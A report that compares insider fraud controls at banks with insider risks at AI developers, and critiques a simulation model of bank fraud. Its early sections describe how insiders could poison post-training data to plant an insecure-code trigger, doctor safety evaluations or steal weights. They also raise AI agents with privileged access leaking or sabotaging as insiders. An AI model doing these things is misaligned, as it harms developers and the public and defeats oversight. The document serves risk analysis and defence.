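# Insider misconduct at AI developers: can bank-style controls and staff ethics predict it?

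## What counts as insider misconduct in a bank and in an AI laboratory

Insider misconduct is harm that people do to an organisation, or through it to outsiders, by abusing the access it gave them. The best-known cases come from banks. Curti and Migueis report in *The information value of past losses in operational risk* that Nick Leeson's rogue trades lost $1.3 billion, enough to destroy Barings Bank, and that Jérôme Kerviel's lost Société Générale more than $7 billion. Supervisors make large banks record such losses, and economists have used the records to study whether banks with tighter controls, better-treated staff or a more honest culture lose less.

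The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of the day, also have to trust their staff with valuable things that they could steal or damage. The most important are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Staff also work on the training infrastructure, meaning the computers, code and data used to train and test models. These companies have no long record of insider losses, and how far the banks' experience can substitute for one depends partly on whether dishonest bankers and dishonest AI engineers do the same sort of thing, which in some respects they don't.

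### Insiders and internal fraud

An insider is an employee, contractor or executive whose authorised access lets them harm the organisation or others. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition. It includes anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, so a repair person with a badge counts. An employee who helps an outside hacker break in is also an insider, though the hacker is not.

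The definition should include executives. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might catch them. Banerjee and Aarne are also concerned about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives do.

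For banks, the standard category is internal fraud. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets capital rules for banks, sorts operational losses (losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events) into seven types. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines internal fraud as losses due to acts "intended to defraud, misappropriate property or circumvent regulations, the law or company policy", where at least one internal party takes part. The category excludes discrimination cases. It covers unauthorised activity, which includes trades that staff deliberately leave unreported and positions they deliberately misprice, and theft and fraud, which includes embezzlement, forgery, bribes and the malicious destruction of assets. A rogue trader who hoped to make money for the bank still counts, because circumventing company policy is enough.

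Insider trading for an employee's own profit is internal fraud, but insider trading on the firm's account falls under "clients, products and business practices", together with market manipulation, money laundering and aggressive selling. Curti and Migueis examined 38 large US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) from 2000 to 2017 and found that the latter category made up 78% of roughly $230 billion in operational losses. Internal fraud and four other types together made up less than 10%. So a finding about a bank's total operational losses is mostly about how the bank treated its customers and markets, and may reveal little about staff who steal.

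### Safety-relevant incidents at an AI developer

A safety-relevant insider incident occurs when an insider deliberately and without authorisation takes model weights, tampers with training, safety work or a deployed model, or dangerously misuses an internal model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar set of harms: theft of weights, sabotage of a company's AI research, and catastrophic misuse. The examples that follow are invented.

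An engineer with access to the storage system could copy a model's weights to a private drive and sell them. Unlike a bank that loses cash from its vault, the developer would still have its own copy. It could not usefully recover the stolen copy, because the buyer could duplicate it, train away its safety behaviour and run it without supervision.

An employee could sabotage training by slipping a few hundred examples into the data for post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Banerjee and Aarne think insiders are especially well placed to do this. Most post-training data is private, and an insider can read the filtering code and design the poisoned examples to get past it. A researcher could also sabotage safety research, for instance by doctoring test results so that a dangerous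 model passes.

An employee can use an internal model dangerously without stealing or tampering with anything. Developers typically use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, and some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. An employee who uses such a version to plan an attack on a power grid has misused it, even if every login was legitimate.

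The remaining type is an unauthorised change to a deployed model. For example, an employee might rewrite a public chatbot's standing instructions so that it pushes the employee's political views on millions of users. A more thorough change would be to replace the model's weights with an altered set. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from the weight files that change if anyone alters them.

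### Hard borders

The definition covers only unauthorised acts. A developer that decides through its normal procedures to skip a safety test may be reckless, but no insider has acted against it. Authorisation is harder to judge when the suspect is the chief executive, who is also the person who gives permission. The sensible test is whether the act broke the law, a published policy or the board's instructions, though people will disagree about cases. US law does not settle the question either, as Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested the main computer-crime statute against employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

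Ordinary trade-secret theft is separate from the theft of model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs and training software, for China's benefit. This was serious insider misconduct, and the engineer might have taken weights if given access to them. But chip designs do not give the thief a working model, and counting the two kinds of theft together would overstate how often weights are stolen.

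The definition used here also excludes carelessness, although CISA's includes it and an engineer who leaves weights on an unprotected server can do as much damage as a thief. Investigators have to infer intent, and a competent saboteur will make the damage look like a bug, so some deliberate acts will be misclassified as carelessness.

Leaks meant to warn the public are harder to classify. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that common government definitions of insider risk include people who believe they are doing right. An employee who gives a journalist a memo about skipped safety tests has deliberately broken confidentiality, but this is not a safety-relevant insider incident because the employee has not taken weights or tampered with anything. Publishing the weights to make the same point would be such an incident, whatever the motive.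 Counting warnings like the memo would also make a company that frightened its staff into silence look safer than it was.

The last question of scope is whether an AI agent that misbehaves counts as an insider. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat AI models with privileged access as insider risks, since a model can leak or sabotage much as a person can. Delaney and colleagues treat human insiders and misbehaving models as separate risks and ask developers for separate evidence on each. Separation is better for a comparison with banks, because there is no evidence that bank controls such as fair pay, background checks or two weeks of holiday change what software does. Insider misconduct here therefore includes a person ordering an agent to copy model weights, but not an agent copying them unprompted. Official guidance has not moved far towards treating AI as an insider. CISA revised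 its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive.

### Controls and ethics measures

A control is a rule or device that limits or reveals what an insider can do. Banks rely mainly on these:

- Separation of duties: the person who makes a trade or payment is not the person who records and checks it. A thief then needs an accomplice.
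- Two-person approval: a large payment needs the consent of a second authorised person. At an AI developer the same rule could cover any copying of weights.
- Limits: each employee can trade or pay out only up to a set amount. Access limits do the same for information.
- Compulsory leave: staff in sensitive jobs must stay away for a fixed period each year while a colleague does their work.
- An independent risk function: a department measures and challenges the risks that others take, and does not answer to the people who profit from them.
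- Audit: reviewers check afterwards whether the records match reality and whether staff followed the other controls.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), last revised in October 2025, calls for compulsory leave of at least two consecutive weeks. Most embezzlement requires the offender's continued presence to move money between accounts or explain away discrepancies. Two weeks is long enough for pending transactions to clear and for a substitute to notice something odd. The bank must also cut off the absent employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions, or the scheme can continue during the leave.

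Compulsory leave, a bank control, may work poorly against the theft of model weights at an AI laboratory, because copying them might take one night and the thief has nothing to maintain afterwards. It would have a better chance against slow sabotage, in which someone has to keep adjusting data or test results.

An ethics measure is any indicator of staff honesty or of efforts to raise it. Vetting means background checks before hiring and sometimes during employment. Ethics training teaches staff the rules and takes them through situations in which they might be tempted to break them. An oath is a formal promise to behave honestly, which some employers ask staff to speak or sign. In culture surveys, staff say, usually anonymously, whether colleagues cut corners and whether it is safe to report them. These measures are not interchangeable, because some, such as hours of training, show only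 what the employer did, and staff can sit through many hours of training without becoming more honest.

How an employer pays, promotes and dismisses staff is related to insider misconduct but separate from it. CISA describes many malicious insiders as people who want to "get even" after a missed promotion, a disappointing bonus or the loss of their job.

### The fraud triangle

The usual account of why trusted people steal comes from the American criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers around 1950. He found three things in each case, which the Open University's *Corporate fraud and criminal behaviour* summarises as a financial problem the person could not or would not share, an opportunity, and a way to rationalise the act. Later writers called these the fraud triangle and shortened them to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The Minnesota Office of the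 State Auditor's *The "Fraud Triangle"* gives as examples a gambling problem (pressure), a gap in the controls (opportunity) and "I'll pay the money back" (rationalisation).

Cressey's claim was narrower than the popular version today. As quoted in AGA's *The Fraud Triangle*, he required that the person have a "non-sharable" financial problem and see that they could solve it secretly by abusing a position of trust. Tickner and Button (2021), in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*, argue that many academics have misunderstood Cressey's role in the theory and overlooked his debt to an earlier researcher, Riemer.

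The triangle is useful for sorting remedies. Controls reduce opportunity, ethics measures address rationalisation, and treating staff decently may relieve some of the pressure. It is less useful for prediction. Cressey interviewed people who had already been convicted, so we cannot tell from his interviews how many cashiers had debts, opportunities and excuses but stole nothing. The triangle also misses some offenders. A reference article from EBSCO reports the objection that some people commit fraud simply because they can, without any financial pressure.

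The fit with AI developers is even looser. Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders there to act from ideology, personal grievance or recruitment by a foreign state. Debt might play a part in recruitment, but an ideologue has no money problem to hide and needs no excuse for an act they believe is right. Delaney and colleagues instead use means, motive and opportunity. Including means makes sense because a powerful internal model can give one employee abilities they would otherwise lack, in a way that a bank clerk's access to a ledger does not.

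### Counting incidents

Frequency is how many incidents occur in a period, and severity is how much harm each does. For the median bank-quarter in Curti and Migueis's sample, the bank had averaged about 68 operational losses of $20,000 or more per quarter over the previous year. Frequency is steadier than severity because one very large loss hardly changes a count of 68 but can multiply the average loss.

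Raw counts mean little without exposure, the quantity over which incidents are counted, such as staff-years or the number of people with access to weights. Two incidents in 400 staff-years is a rate of 5 per 1,000; two incidents in 4,000 staff-years is a rate of 0.5. (Curti and Migueis, like many writers on banking, use "exposure" for how much a bank stands to lose, which is a different idea.)

The detection rate is the share of incidents that the organisation discovers. The number on record is roughly

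recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × detection rate

so a company that looks harder will tend to find more. Legal duties to report, such as California's for critical safety incidents at frontier developers, can only reach what the developer has noticed.

### Prediction and cause

A measure can predict incidents without preventing any. Imagine a bank with 200 branches that offers each manager an optional ethics course for the staff. Half the managers accept. Over the next year the 100 branches that took the course have 12 thefts and the other 100 have 28. Now suppose that the managers who accept courses are mostly the ones who also count the cash every evening:

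| Branches | Number | Thefts | Thefts per 100 branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course, evening count | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| Course, no evening count | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| No course, evening count | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| No course, no evening count | 90 | 27 | 30 |

Among branches that handle the cash count the same way, the course makes no difference. It is still a useful predictor, because a bank that knew only which branches took it could tell which half to audit. But paying for the course in the other 100 branches would prevent nothing. The evening count looks like a better use of money, though it too might only be a sign of a conscientious manager. To find out, the bank would have to choose at random which branches start counting.

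The opposite error is also possible. Banks often tighten controls after a theft, so a bank with strict controls can have a bad record even if the controls work.

Curti and Migueis find that a bank's past losses predict its future losses in every category, including internal fraud, but they do not claim that past losses cause future ones. They explain that past losses are a proxy for things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of the bank's controls, its risk culture and its appetite for risk. A supervisor can use this to decide which bank to inspect first. It is much less useful for an AI developer with no recorded incidents, because an empty record may mean good controls, good luck or poor detection.

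## A simulation model of bank fraud driven by controls and staff ethics

Curti and Migueis used past losses as a stand-in for controls and culture, which are hard to measure. Paredes and Vega (2020), in *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking*, instead wrote controls and staff ethics into a set of equations and used a computer to simulate the losses. Their model covers retail banking, which provides current accounts, cards, loans and mortgages to ordinary customers. As far as Paredes and Vega know, it was the first published quantitative model of internal fraud in finance.

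In Paredes and Vega's simulation, banks with stronger controls suffer far fewer frauds. They assumed this effect when they wrote the equations, so the result is not evidence that controls work. The model is still worth going through in detail because a reader could easily mistake its output for data, and because the equations show what a real test would have to measure.

Paredes and Vega simulated losses because they could not get records of real ones. Large banks pool their loss records through the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX), which keeps the database private. They had access only to published summaries of the losses and the member banks' annual reports.

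### The loss equation

The simulation runs from 2006 to 2010, one business day at a time. For each bank on each day, the loss is

l = α_0 × ramp(α_1 + α_c × c + α_y × y + α_q × q + ξ)

The symbols mean:

- l: the loss from internal fraud that day
- c: the bank's level of controls
- y: the scale of its retail business, such as gross income
- q: the "ethical quality" of its staff, the opposite of their propensity to commit fraud
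- ξ: a random shock, covering everything else that might set off a fraud
- α_c, α_y and α_q: the strength and direction of the effects of controls, scale and ethical quality
- α_1: a constant
- α_0: a multiplier that sets the overall size of losses

The ramp function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the terms in the bracket add up to −3, there is no loss that day. If they add up to 0.5, the loss is half of α_0. The total should be negative on most days, so a fraud happens only when an unusually large shock pushes it above zero. Tighter controls lower the total, which makes frauds rarer and the remaining ones smaller. *A Dynamical Approach to Operational Risk Measurement* (Bardoscia and Bellotti, 2012) had used the same type of function for operational losses in general.

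Shocks carry over from one day to the next:

ξ today = ρ × ξ yesterday + σ × μ

Here μ is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, ρ is the share of yesterday's shock that persists, and σ is the typical size of new shocks. This size also changes over time:

σ² today = β_0 + β_1 × ξ² + β_2 × σ² yesterday

β_0 is a constant, β_1 determines how far a large shock raises the size of later ones, and β_2 determines how long the turbulence lasts. With high values of ρ and β_2, frauds come in clusters.

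### Controls that tighten after losses

Paredes and Vega could not observe controls, so they gave them an equation of their own:

c today = ρ_c × 2C / (1 + exp(γ × (L/Y − λ))) + (1 − ρ_c) × c yesterday

C is the bank's normal level of controls. L is its average recorded loss so far and Y is its average retail income, so L/Y is the share of income it has recorded as lost to fraud. λ is the share it is willing to lose. γ, which is negative, sets how strongly the bank reacts, and ρ_c (between 0 and 1) sets how fast.

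When losses equal the tolerated level, the exponential equals 1 and controls settle at C, but as losses exceed that level, the exponential shrinks and controls rise towards a ceiling of 2C. This is a reasonable description of how banks behave, and it means that a bank with a bad record can have strict controls because of its past losses.

The equation also uses recorded losses rather than true ones, so a bank that fails to notice its frauds has no reason to tighten its controls. Likewise, if an AI developer had no recorded insider incidents, its controls would never rise above C, however many incidents it had missed.

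With the values that Paredes and Vega publish, however, the feedback has almost no effect. They set γ at −0.5 and λ at 0.0003, meaning that banks tolerate losses of 0.03% of income. If a bank whose normal level C is 0.5 loses 1% of its income to fraud, more than thirty times what it tolerates, the exponential is exp(−0.5 × 0.0097), or about 0.995, and controls settle at 0.501. If the bank lost its entire income, controls would rise only to 0.62. So unless Paredes and Vega measured the loss ratio on some other scale, a bank's control level in the simulation is roughly the C they assigned it.

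They set C for each bank by counting how often terms such as "operational risk" appear per page of its annual report, then rescaling the results to run from 0.3 to 0.7. They call this a proxy for awareness of operational risk. It may be one, but a bank can also write at length about operational risk because its regulator expects it to, or because it has just had a scandal. The count also doesn't measure actual controls, such as whether a second person has to approve large payments.

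### Ethical quality without a measure of ethics

The equation for staff ethics has a similar form:

q today = ρ_q × 2Q / (1 + exp(δ × (a − A) × (e − E))) + (1 − ρ_q) × q yesterday

Q is the average ethical quality across banks, set at 0.7 in the model. The bank's labour productivity is a and its number of employees per branch is e, while A and E are the averages of these for all banks. The positive number δ sets how sensitive ethical quality is to productivity and employees per branch, and ρ_q sets how fast ethical quality changes.

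Paredes and Vega base their reasoning on the fraud triangle and a book on "people risk". They take high productivity as a sign that employees know the bank's processes well, which gives them the opportunity to cheat. They take crowded branches as a sign of more frequent "inappropriate interactions", and add that banks with fewer staff can screen them better. Ethical quality should therefore be low where productive people work in large branches.

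The formula does give that result, but it multiplies the two differences together, so the product is also positive when both are negative. The table below shows the level at which q settles for four invented banks, using the paper's δ of 0.2. Each bank differs from the average by 2 units of productivity and 5 employees per branch.

| Productivity | Employees per branch | Ethical quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
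| Above average | Above average | 0.17 |
| Above average | Below average | 1.23 |
| Below average | Above average | 1.23 |
| Below average | Below average | 0.17 |

In the model, small branches with unproductive staff are as dishonest as large branches with productive staff, and Paredes and Vega don't explain why. A bank that is exactly average in either size or staff productivity gets 0.70, regardless of the other.

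The authors did not measure honesty. The bank-specific part of δ comes from another word count, of terms such as "employees" and "human resources". The authors assume that banks which write more about their staff look after them better, and that ethical quality at those banks is less sensitive to size and productivity. The model includes none of the usual ethics measures (vetting, training, oaths or culture surveys). It would be more accurate to call q an index of branch size and productivity.

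The assumption about crowded branches is also open to doubt. Prokop and Pakhchanyan (2019) studied loss data from banks in German-speaking countries and found that having more staff was associated with lower losses in retail banking, though they looked at the number of staff rather than staff per branch.

### The €20,000 threshold

The model distinguishes the true loss, l, from the loss in the database. The bank records l + η, where η is a random measurement error that averages zero, and reports the event to ORX only if the recorded amount exceeds €20,000. Small thefts are therefore missing from the database, as they are from real loss databases.

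Paredes and Vega assume that a bank learns of each fraud as soon as it happens, but Curti and Mihov (2020), in *Catch the Thief!*, found that large US banks took 33 days on average to discover an internal fraud, or 172 days when larger frauds are given more weight. The model also has no detection rate, so a fraud above the €20,000 threshold goes unrecorded only if measurement error pulls it below that amount. This omission would be serious for an AI developer, because a competent thief of model weights might never be discovered.

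### Fitting the model to the ORX summary

The ORX summary lists 4,357 internal fraud events in retail banking from 2006 to 2010, with gross losses of €880 million, or about €202,000 per event. Banks joined and left the sample during this period. Paredes and Vega count 39 banks up to the end of 2008, 45 in 2009 and 48 in 2010. That makes 210 bank-years, or about 21 events per bank per year. The rate would be about 17 if all 52 banks in the sample had reported throughout.

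The model has 13 parameters for each bank, which by the authors' count makes about 672 values to set. They reduced these to 20 by choosing one average value for each parameter and, in most cases, adjusting it for each bank using a published figure such as employees per branch. For example, a bank with twice the average number of employees per branch gets twice the average α_1 and half the average α_c. The idea is that controls work better where fewer people share an office, which is another assumption about the effect of controls built in before the simulation starts.

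A search procedure then chose the average α values to bring the mean size of simulated losses close to the real mean. It gave extra weight to making sure almost every bank had some losses. The authors adjusted β_0 to match the number of events.

So the model rests on only two real figures for internal fraud, the industry-wide number of events and their total cost. Its five α values, including the effects of controls and ethics, had to come from these two figures. Many combinations of values would fit equally well, so the figures cannot establish even the direction of the effects. For example, a modeller could weaken the effect of controls, lower the constant to compensate, and still get €202,000 per event.

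Paredes and Vega ran the simulation 500 times with different random shocks. Each run produced a possible five-year history of fraud at all the banks, and they plotted its totals against the true ORX totals. Because they had tuned the model to those ORX totals, agreement between the two would show that the fitting worked, but not that the model had successfully predicted fraud.

In the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title, Paredes and Vega (2024) also report that the simulated losses resemble real ones in their "tail behavior", meaning how often very large losses occur. This is a harder test and is useful to a bank deciding how much capital to hold, but it is not evidence about whether controls or ethics produced the pattern.

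### The regressions and the circularity objection

The last step was to run regressions on the simulated losses as if they were real data. One regression models how many loss events a bank has in a year, and another models how large the losses are.

The coefficient on controls is −3.50 (standard error 0.575) in the regression for the number of events. Coefficients in such models normally act on the logarithm of the expected count, so raising the control index from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies expected events by exp(−3.50 × 0.4), or about 0.25. A bank that expected 20 frauds a year would then expect about 5. The coefficient for the size of losses is −0.40, so the same improvement makes the typical loss about 15% smaller.

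Paredes and Vega found that losses fall as controls rise because they simulated the losses with an equation that gives controls a large negative effect. With a positive α_c, the same regressions would have shown controls causing fraud. The small standard error doesn't make the results evidence about real banks, since it measures how precisely the regression recovers a relation they put into the equation, and anyone can shrink it by simulating more histories.

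The authors acknowledge this for the size of losses. They find that controls and assets per employee reduce it while employees per branch increase it, and they write that these effects are "embedded in the loss model calibration or specification". They don't say this about the number of events, where controls have a much larger effect, but it applies equally there.

Because the feedback has so little effect, an improvement from 0.3 to 0.7 amounts to moving from the bank whose annual reports mention operational risk least to the one whose reports mention it most. No bank could expect to cut fraud by three quarters just by mentioning operational risk more often in its reports.

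Neither regression includes the ethical quality of staff as a variable, so the effect of ethics lacks even this circular kind of support. Paredes and Vega therefore give no estimate of how much fraud a more honest workforce would prevent.

### Signs and values that do not match

Several of the printed parameter values contradict the authors' own description of the model.

| Parameter | Described in the text as | Printed value |
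| --- | --- | --- |
| α_y, effect of income | Positive (more business, more fraud) | −1.587 |
| α_q, effect of ethical quality | Negative (better ethics, less fraud) | +0.052 |
| ρ_c, speed of controls | About 0.011 | 0.10 |
| ρ_q, speed of ethical quality | Below 0.011 | 0.05 |
| ρ, persistence of shocks | Between 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.70 |
| β_2, persistence of turbulence | Between 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.70 |

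With the printed signs, more honest staff steal slightly more. The most likely explanation is that the rows for income and ethical quality were swapped by mistake, because swapping them back would make both signs agree with the text. It would also make the effect of ethics much larger. Raising ethical quality from 0.17 to 1.23, the range in the table of invented banks, changes the total in the bracket by 0.06 with the printed value and by −1.7 with the swapped one. For comparison, the printed values of ρ and the βs imply shocks with a standard deviation of about 1.2. So ethics has either almost no effect in this model or a large one, depending on whether there is a misprint.

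The printed speeds are also far from what the paper's reasoning implies, though this matters less for the argument. By that reasoning, a bank needs about 65 working days to complete half of a change in its controls, and longer for half of a change in staff ethics. At the printed speeds, half of the change in controls takes about 7 working days, and half of the change in the ethics of an entire workforce takes about 14. The shocks were meant to have low persistence because earlier research had found little clustering in internal fraud, but their persistence of 0.70 is not low.

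The printed value of α_c, −275.291, is a more basic problem. At a control level of 0.5, it contributes −138 to the bracket, against a constant of about +17. With shocks of around 1.2, an average bank would never have a loss. Either the program used an unstated scale for at least one variable, or the table contains another mistake. In both cases, nobody could reproduce the simulation from the printed values.

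### The defence from economic growth and corruption

Paredes and Vega answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that the simulated losses correlate with economic growth and corruption, neither of which they built into the model. An extra percentage point of GDP growth in a bank's home country is associated with about 14% more fraud events and slightly larger ones. Losses are also larger in countries that score badly on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, although the number of events is unrelated to the score. They call these correlations "remarkable" and take them as validation, since other researchers have found that real bank fraud rises when the economy is doing well.

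The argument has some merit. Curti and Mihov found in real US records that banks lose more to fraud in booms, though outsiders caused about 90% of those losses. A model whose losses moved in the wrong direction with the economy would also have a serious flaw.

Growth and corruption cannot "significantly cause fraud losses" in this simulation, as Paredes and Vega write, because neither is part of the process that generated the losses. The shocks are random and unrelated to any country, so any correlation must come from chance or from inputs such as staff numbers, branches, income and the wording of annual reports. Banks in the same country tend to have similar branches, and banks everywhere changed size and rewrote their annual reports between the boom of 2006 and the crash. The correlation therefore reflects patterns in the inputs, which the equations pass on to the simulated losses.

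The growth result is also a weak test, because almost any outcome would have matched some earlier study. The authors describe the evidence on operational losses and the economy as inconclusive, and they cite a paper by Abdymomunov and colleagues that found larger losses in downturns. The link between growth and the size of losses also stops being statistically significant after allowing for the financial crisis, although the link with the number of events remains significant.

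The corruption result is weak evidence for a different reason. Paredes and Vega present it as a new discovery, so it can't confirm that the simulation is realistic, because nobody has found the same thing in real data. *Macroenvironmental determinants of operational loss severity* (Cope, Piche and Walter, 2012) was the closest real evidence they had, and it found that the size of frauds correlated with insider trading, constraints on executives and the rule of law. But when Paredes and Vega add a rule-of-law score to their own regression, stronger rule of law is associated with larger simulated losses, while less corruption is still associated with smaller ones. It is hard to believe that both associations are real, yet by their own criterion this regression fits better than the one they chose as their main result.

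Even if both correlations were solid, they would not show whether controls reduce fraud. A model with α_c set to zero might produce the same correlations, and the authors do not report trying one. Comparing each bank's predicted losses with its actual losses would have been more informative, but would have required the private ORX records.

Paredes Leandro (2017), in the doctoral thesis *An internal fraud model for operational losses*, originally used the model to compare ways a bank can combine its own loss records with those of other banks when it calculates how much capital to hold. Simulated losses suit this comparison because the researcher knows the true answer and can see which method comes closest.

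Paredes and Vega suggest that someone with access to the ORX data could estimate the parameters properly. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events. Besides loss amounts, the researcher would need to know what controls each bank had before its losses occurred, and would need a measure of staff honesty that did not come from counting words.

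## Bank loss records: do better controls go with fewer losses?

Large US banks have to report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve, so economists there can study actual losses. Researchers elsewhere mostly use losses that became public, or falls in banks' share prices. These studies generally find that banks with weaker risk management do worse. However, they measure risk management broadly, such as by the rank of the chief risk officer, and few look at internal fraud separately. None estimates how much internal fraud a particular control, such as two-person approval, prevents.

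### Past losses as a predictor

Curti and Migueis used records of 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 to try to predict each bank's total loss in the next quarter from its losses over the previous four. They allowed for the bank's size, profits, capital, mix of income and share-price volatility, and for the state of the economy. A bank's total loss in the next quarter is about 0.85% higher when its past losses are 1% more frequent, but only about 0.39% higher when they are 1% larger on average. Frequency also predicts very bad quarters. When past losses are 1% more frequent, the loss that a bank exceeds in one quarter out of twenty is about 0.89% higher.

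They then repeated the analysis for each type of loss, using only the bank's past losses of that type. The table shows roughly how many per cent higher the next quarter's loss is when the past total, or the past frequency, is 1% higher.

| Type of loss | Past total | Past frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External fraud | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 0.66 | 0.74 |
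| Internal fraud | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Damage to physical assets | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.18 |

Internal fraud is harder to predict than most other types of loss. The coefficient for past frequency is lower for internal fraud than for any other type except damage to physical assets, which often comes from bad weather. A bank's past frauds, size and finances together account for about 46% of the variation in its internal fraud losses, compared with 80% for external fraud. The average size of a bank's past internal frauds has no detectable predictive value in these records.

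The percentages are only rough for internal fraud because Curti and Migueis used the logarithm of one plus the loss in millions of dollars. This lets them keep quarters with no losses, but it distorts the percentages when losses are small. In dollar terms, if a bank that averaged one internal fraud per quarter would typically lose $1 million to internal fraud in the next quarter, a similar bank that averaged three would lose about $1.6 million.

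The weak result for damage to physical assets fits Curti and Migueis's view that past losses reflect slow-changing things such as controls and culture, since a bank's culture can't prevent natural disasters such as hurricanes. But they did not directly measure controls or culture in these regressions, and losses might persist for other reasons. For example, a bank may be in a line of business that attracts fraud, or one badly designed product may produce losses for several years.

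To rule out some of these explanations, they added bank fixed effects to the regression for all types of loss combined. Fixed effects remove permanent differences between banks, so the regression compares each bank with its own average. The coefficient for past frequency fell only from 0.80 to 0.78, but the coefficient for past severity fell from 0.39 to 0.06 and was no longer significant. So when a bank has more losses than usual, it tends to lose more money in the next quarter too, and permanent differences between banks don't explain this.

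Losses at other banks also help predict a bank's own losses. If losses across the rest of the industry are 1% more frequent, a bank's total loss in the next quarter is about 0.59% higher, after accounting for its own past losses. Curti and Migueis conclude that banks should keep sharing their loss data.

### The risk-management index

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure risk management itself. They read the annual filings of 72 large bank holding companies for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things about each bank:

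- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the risk committee met more often than the average for all the banks

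They combined the six into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights to capture as much of the variation between banks as possible. The index measures how much status risk managers have and how closely the board supervises risk. It does not cover the controls that would stop a thief, such as separation of duties or compulsory leave.

The pay item is partly estimated, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. If the chief risk officer was not among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. If a bank had no chief risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could find it, so the bank could still score well on this item. They argue that this substitution makes it harder to find a benefit from strong risk management, and they report stronger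 results when they give such banks a zero.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher in the previous year had 5.4% lower tail risk, which would mean an average fall of about 4.4%. With bank fixed effects, tail risk was 13.2% lower, which would mean a fall of about 4.1%. Banks with a high index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

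The estimate may be larger with fixed effects because risky banks tend to build strong risk departments. Banks with a high index had more bad loans, less capital and larger derivatives businesses. In a simple comparison, these risks partly offset the benefit of good risk management, and the raw correlation between the index and tail risk was not significant.

However, none of this is about insiders, since a bank's shares can collapse because its mortgages go bad, even if its staff are honest. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, in *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, also object to market-based measures of risk because investors do not know all the risks managers take. For example, a rogue trader's hidden positions affect the share price only once somebody finds them.

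The index did not predict actual operational losses when Curti and Migueis tested it on 530 quarterly observations ending in 2013. It was not significant on its own (p = 0.18) or after they added past losses (p = 0.56), while the past frequency of losses remained a strong predictor (coefficient 0.94). Ellul and Yerramilli's share-price results are therefore poor evidence about fraud. Risk management may still reduce operational losses, because the index is a crude measure of it. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so one of the index's six items no longer distinguished between banks.

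A bank can also learn little from the index about what to change. Ellul and Yerramilli split it into the chief risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee. Neither part was significantly related to tail risk when they included bank fixed effects.

### Supervisors' findings and ratings

Bank examiners can see things that do not appear in annual filings. When the Federal Reserve judges that a bank's handling of operational risk falls short of requirements, it issues a formal finding that the bank must address. Curti and Migueis counted each bank's open findings at the start of each quarter. The median was one and the average was between four and five.

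Banks with more open findings lose more, even among banks with similar loss records. A bank with five open findings has estimated losses about 12% higher in the next quarter than a similar bank with one. But the number of open findings improves predictions only slightly over past losses alone, and it isn't statistically significant when past losses are left out of the regression (p = 0.18).

Examiners also give each bank an overall rating for its risk management. Abdymomunov and Mihov (2017), in *Operational Risk and Risk Management Quality*, compared such ratings with operational risk at US bank holding companies and found that worse ratings went with higher risk. Of all the studies here, theirs comes closest to answering whether better controls go with fewer losses, because examiners judge how risk management works in practice. But examiners also know about the bank's past losses. If they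 mark a bank down because it has just lost a lot of money, and losses persist, the rating will predict losses even if the examiners have learned nothing about its controls.

Closer supervision might reduce losses too, and Curti and Migueis give some indirect evidence on this. They allowed for how long each bank had been subject to the Federal Reserve's annual review of large banks' capital plans, which brings tighter supervision. Ten more quarters under the review went with losses about 30% lower when they dated each loss to when it occurred, but only about 10% lower when they dated it to when it reached the accounts. Late discovery probably explains part of the difference, because banks may not yet have discovered some of their recent losses.

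An AI developer would make the same mistake if it introduced new controls this year and judged them by the number of this year's incidents it knew about at the end of December. The controls would seem more effective than they were, because some incidents would not yet have been discovered.

### Losses that became public

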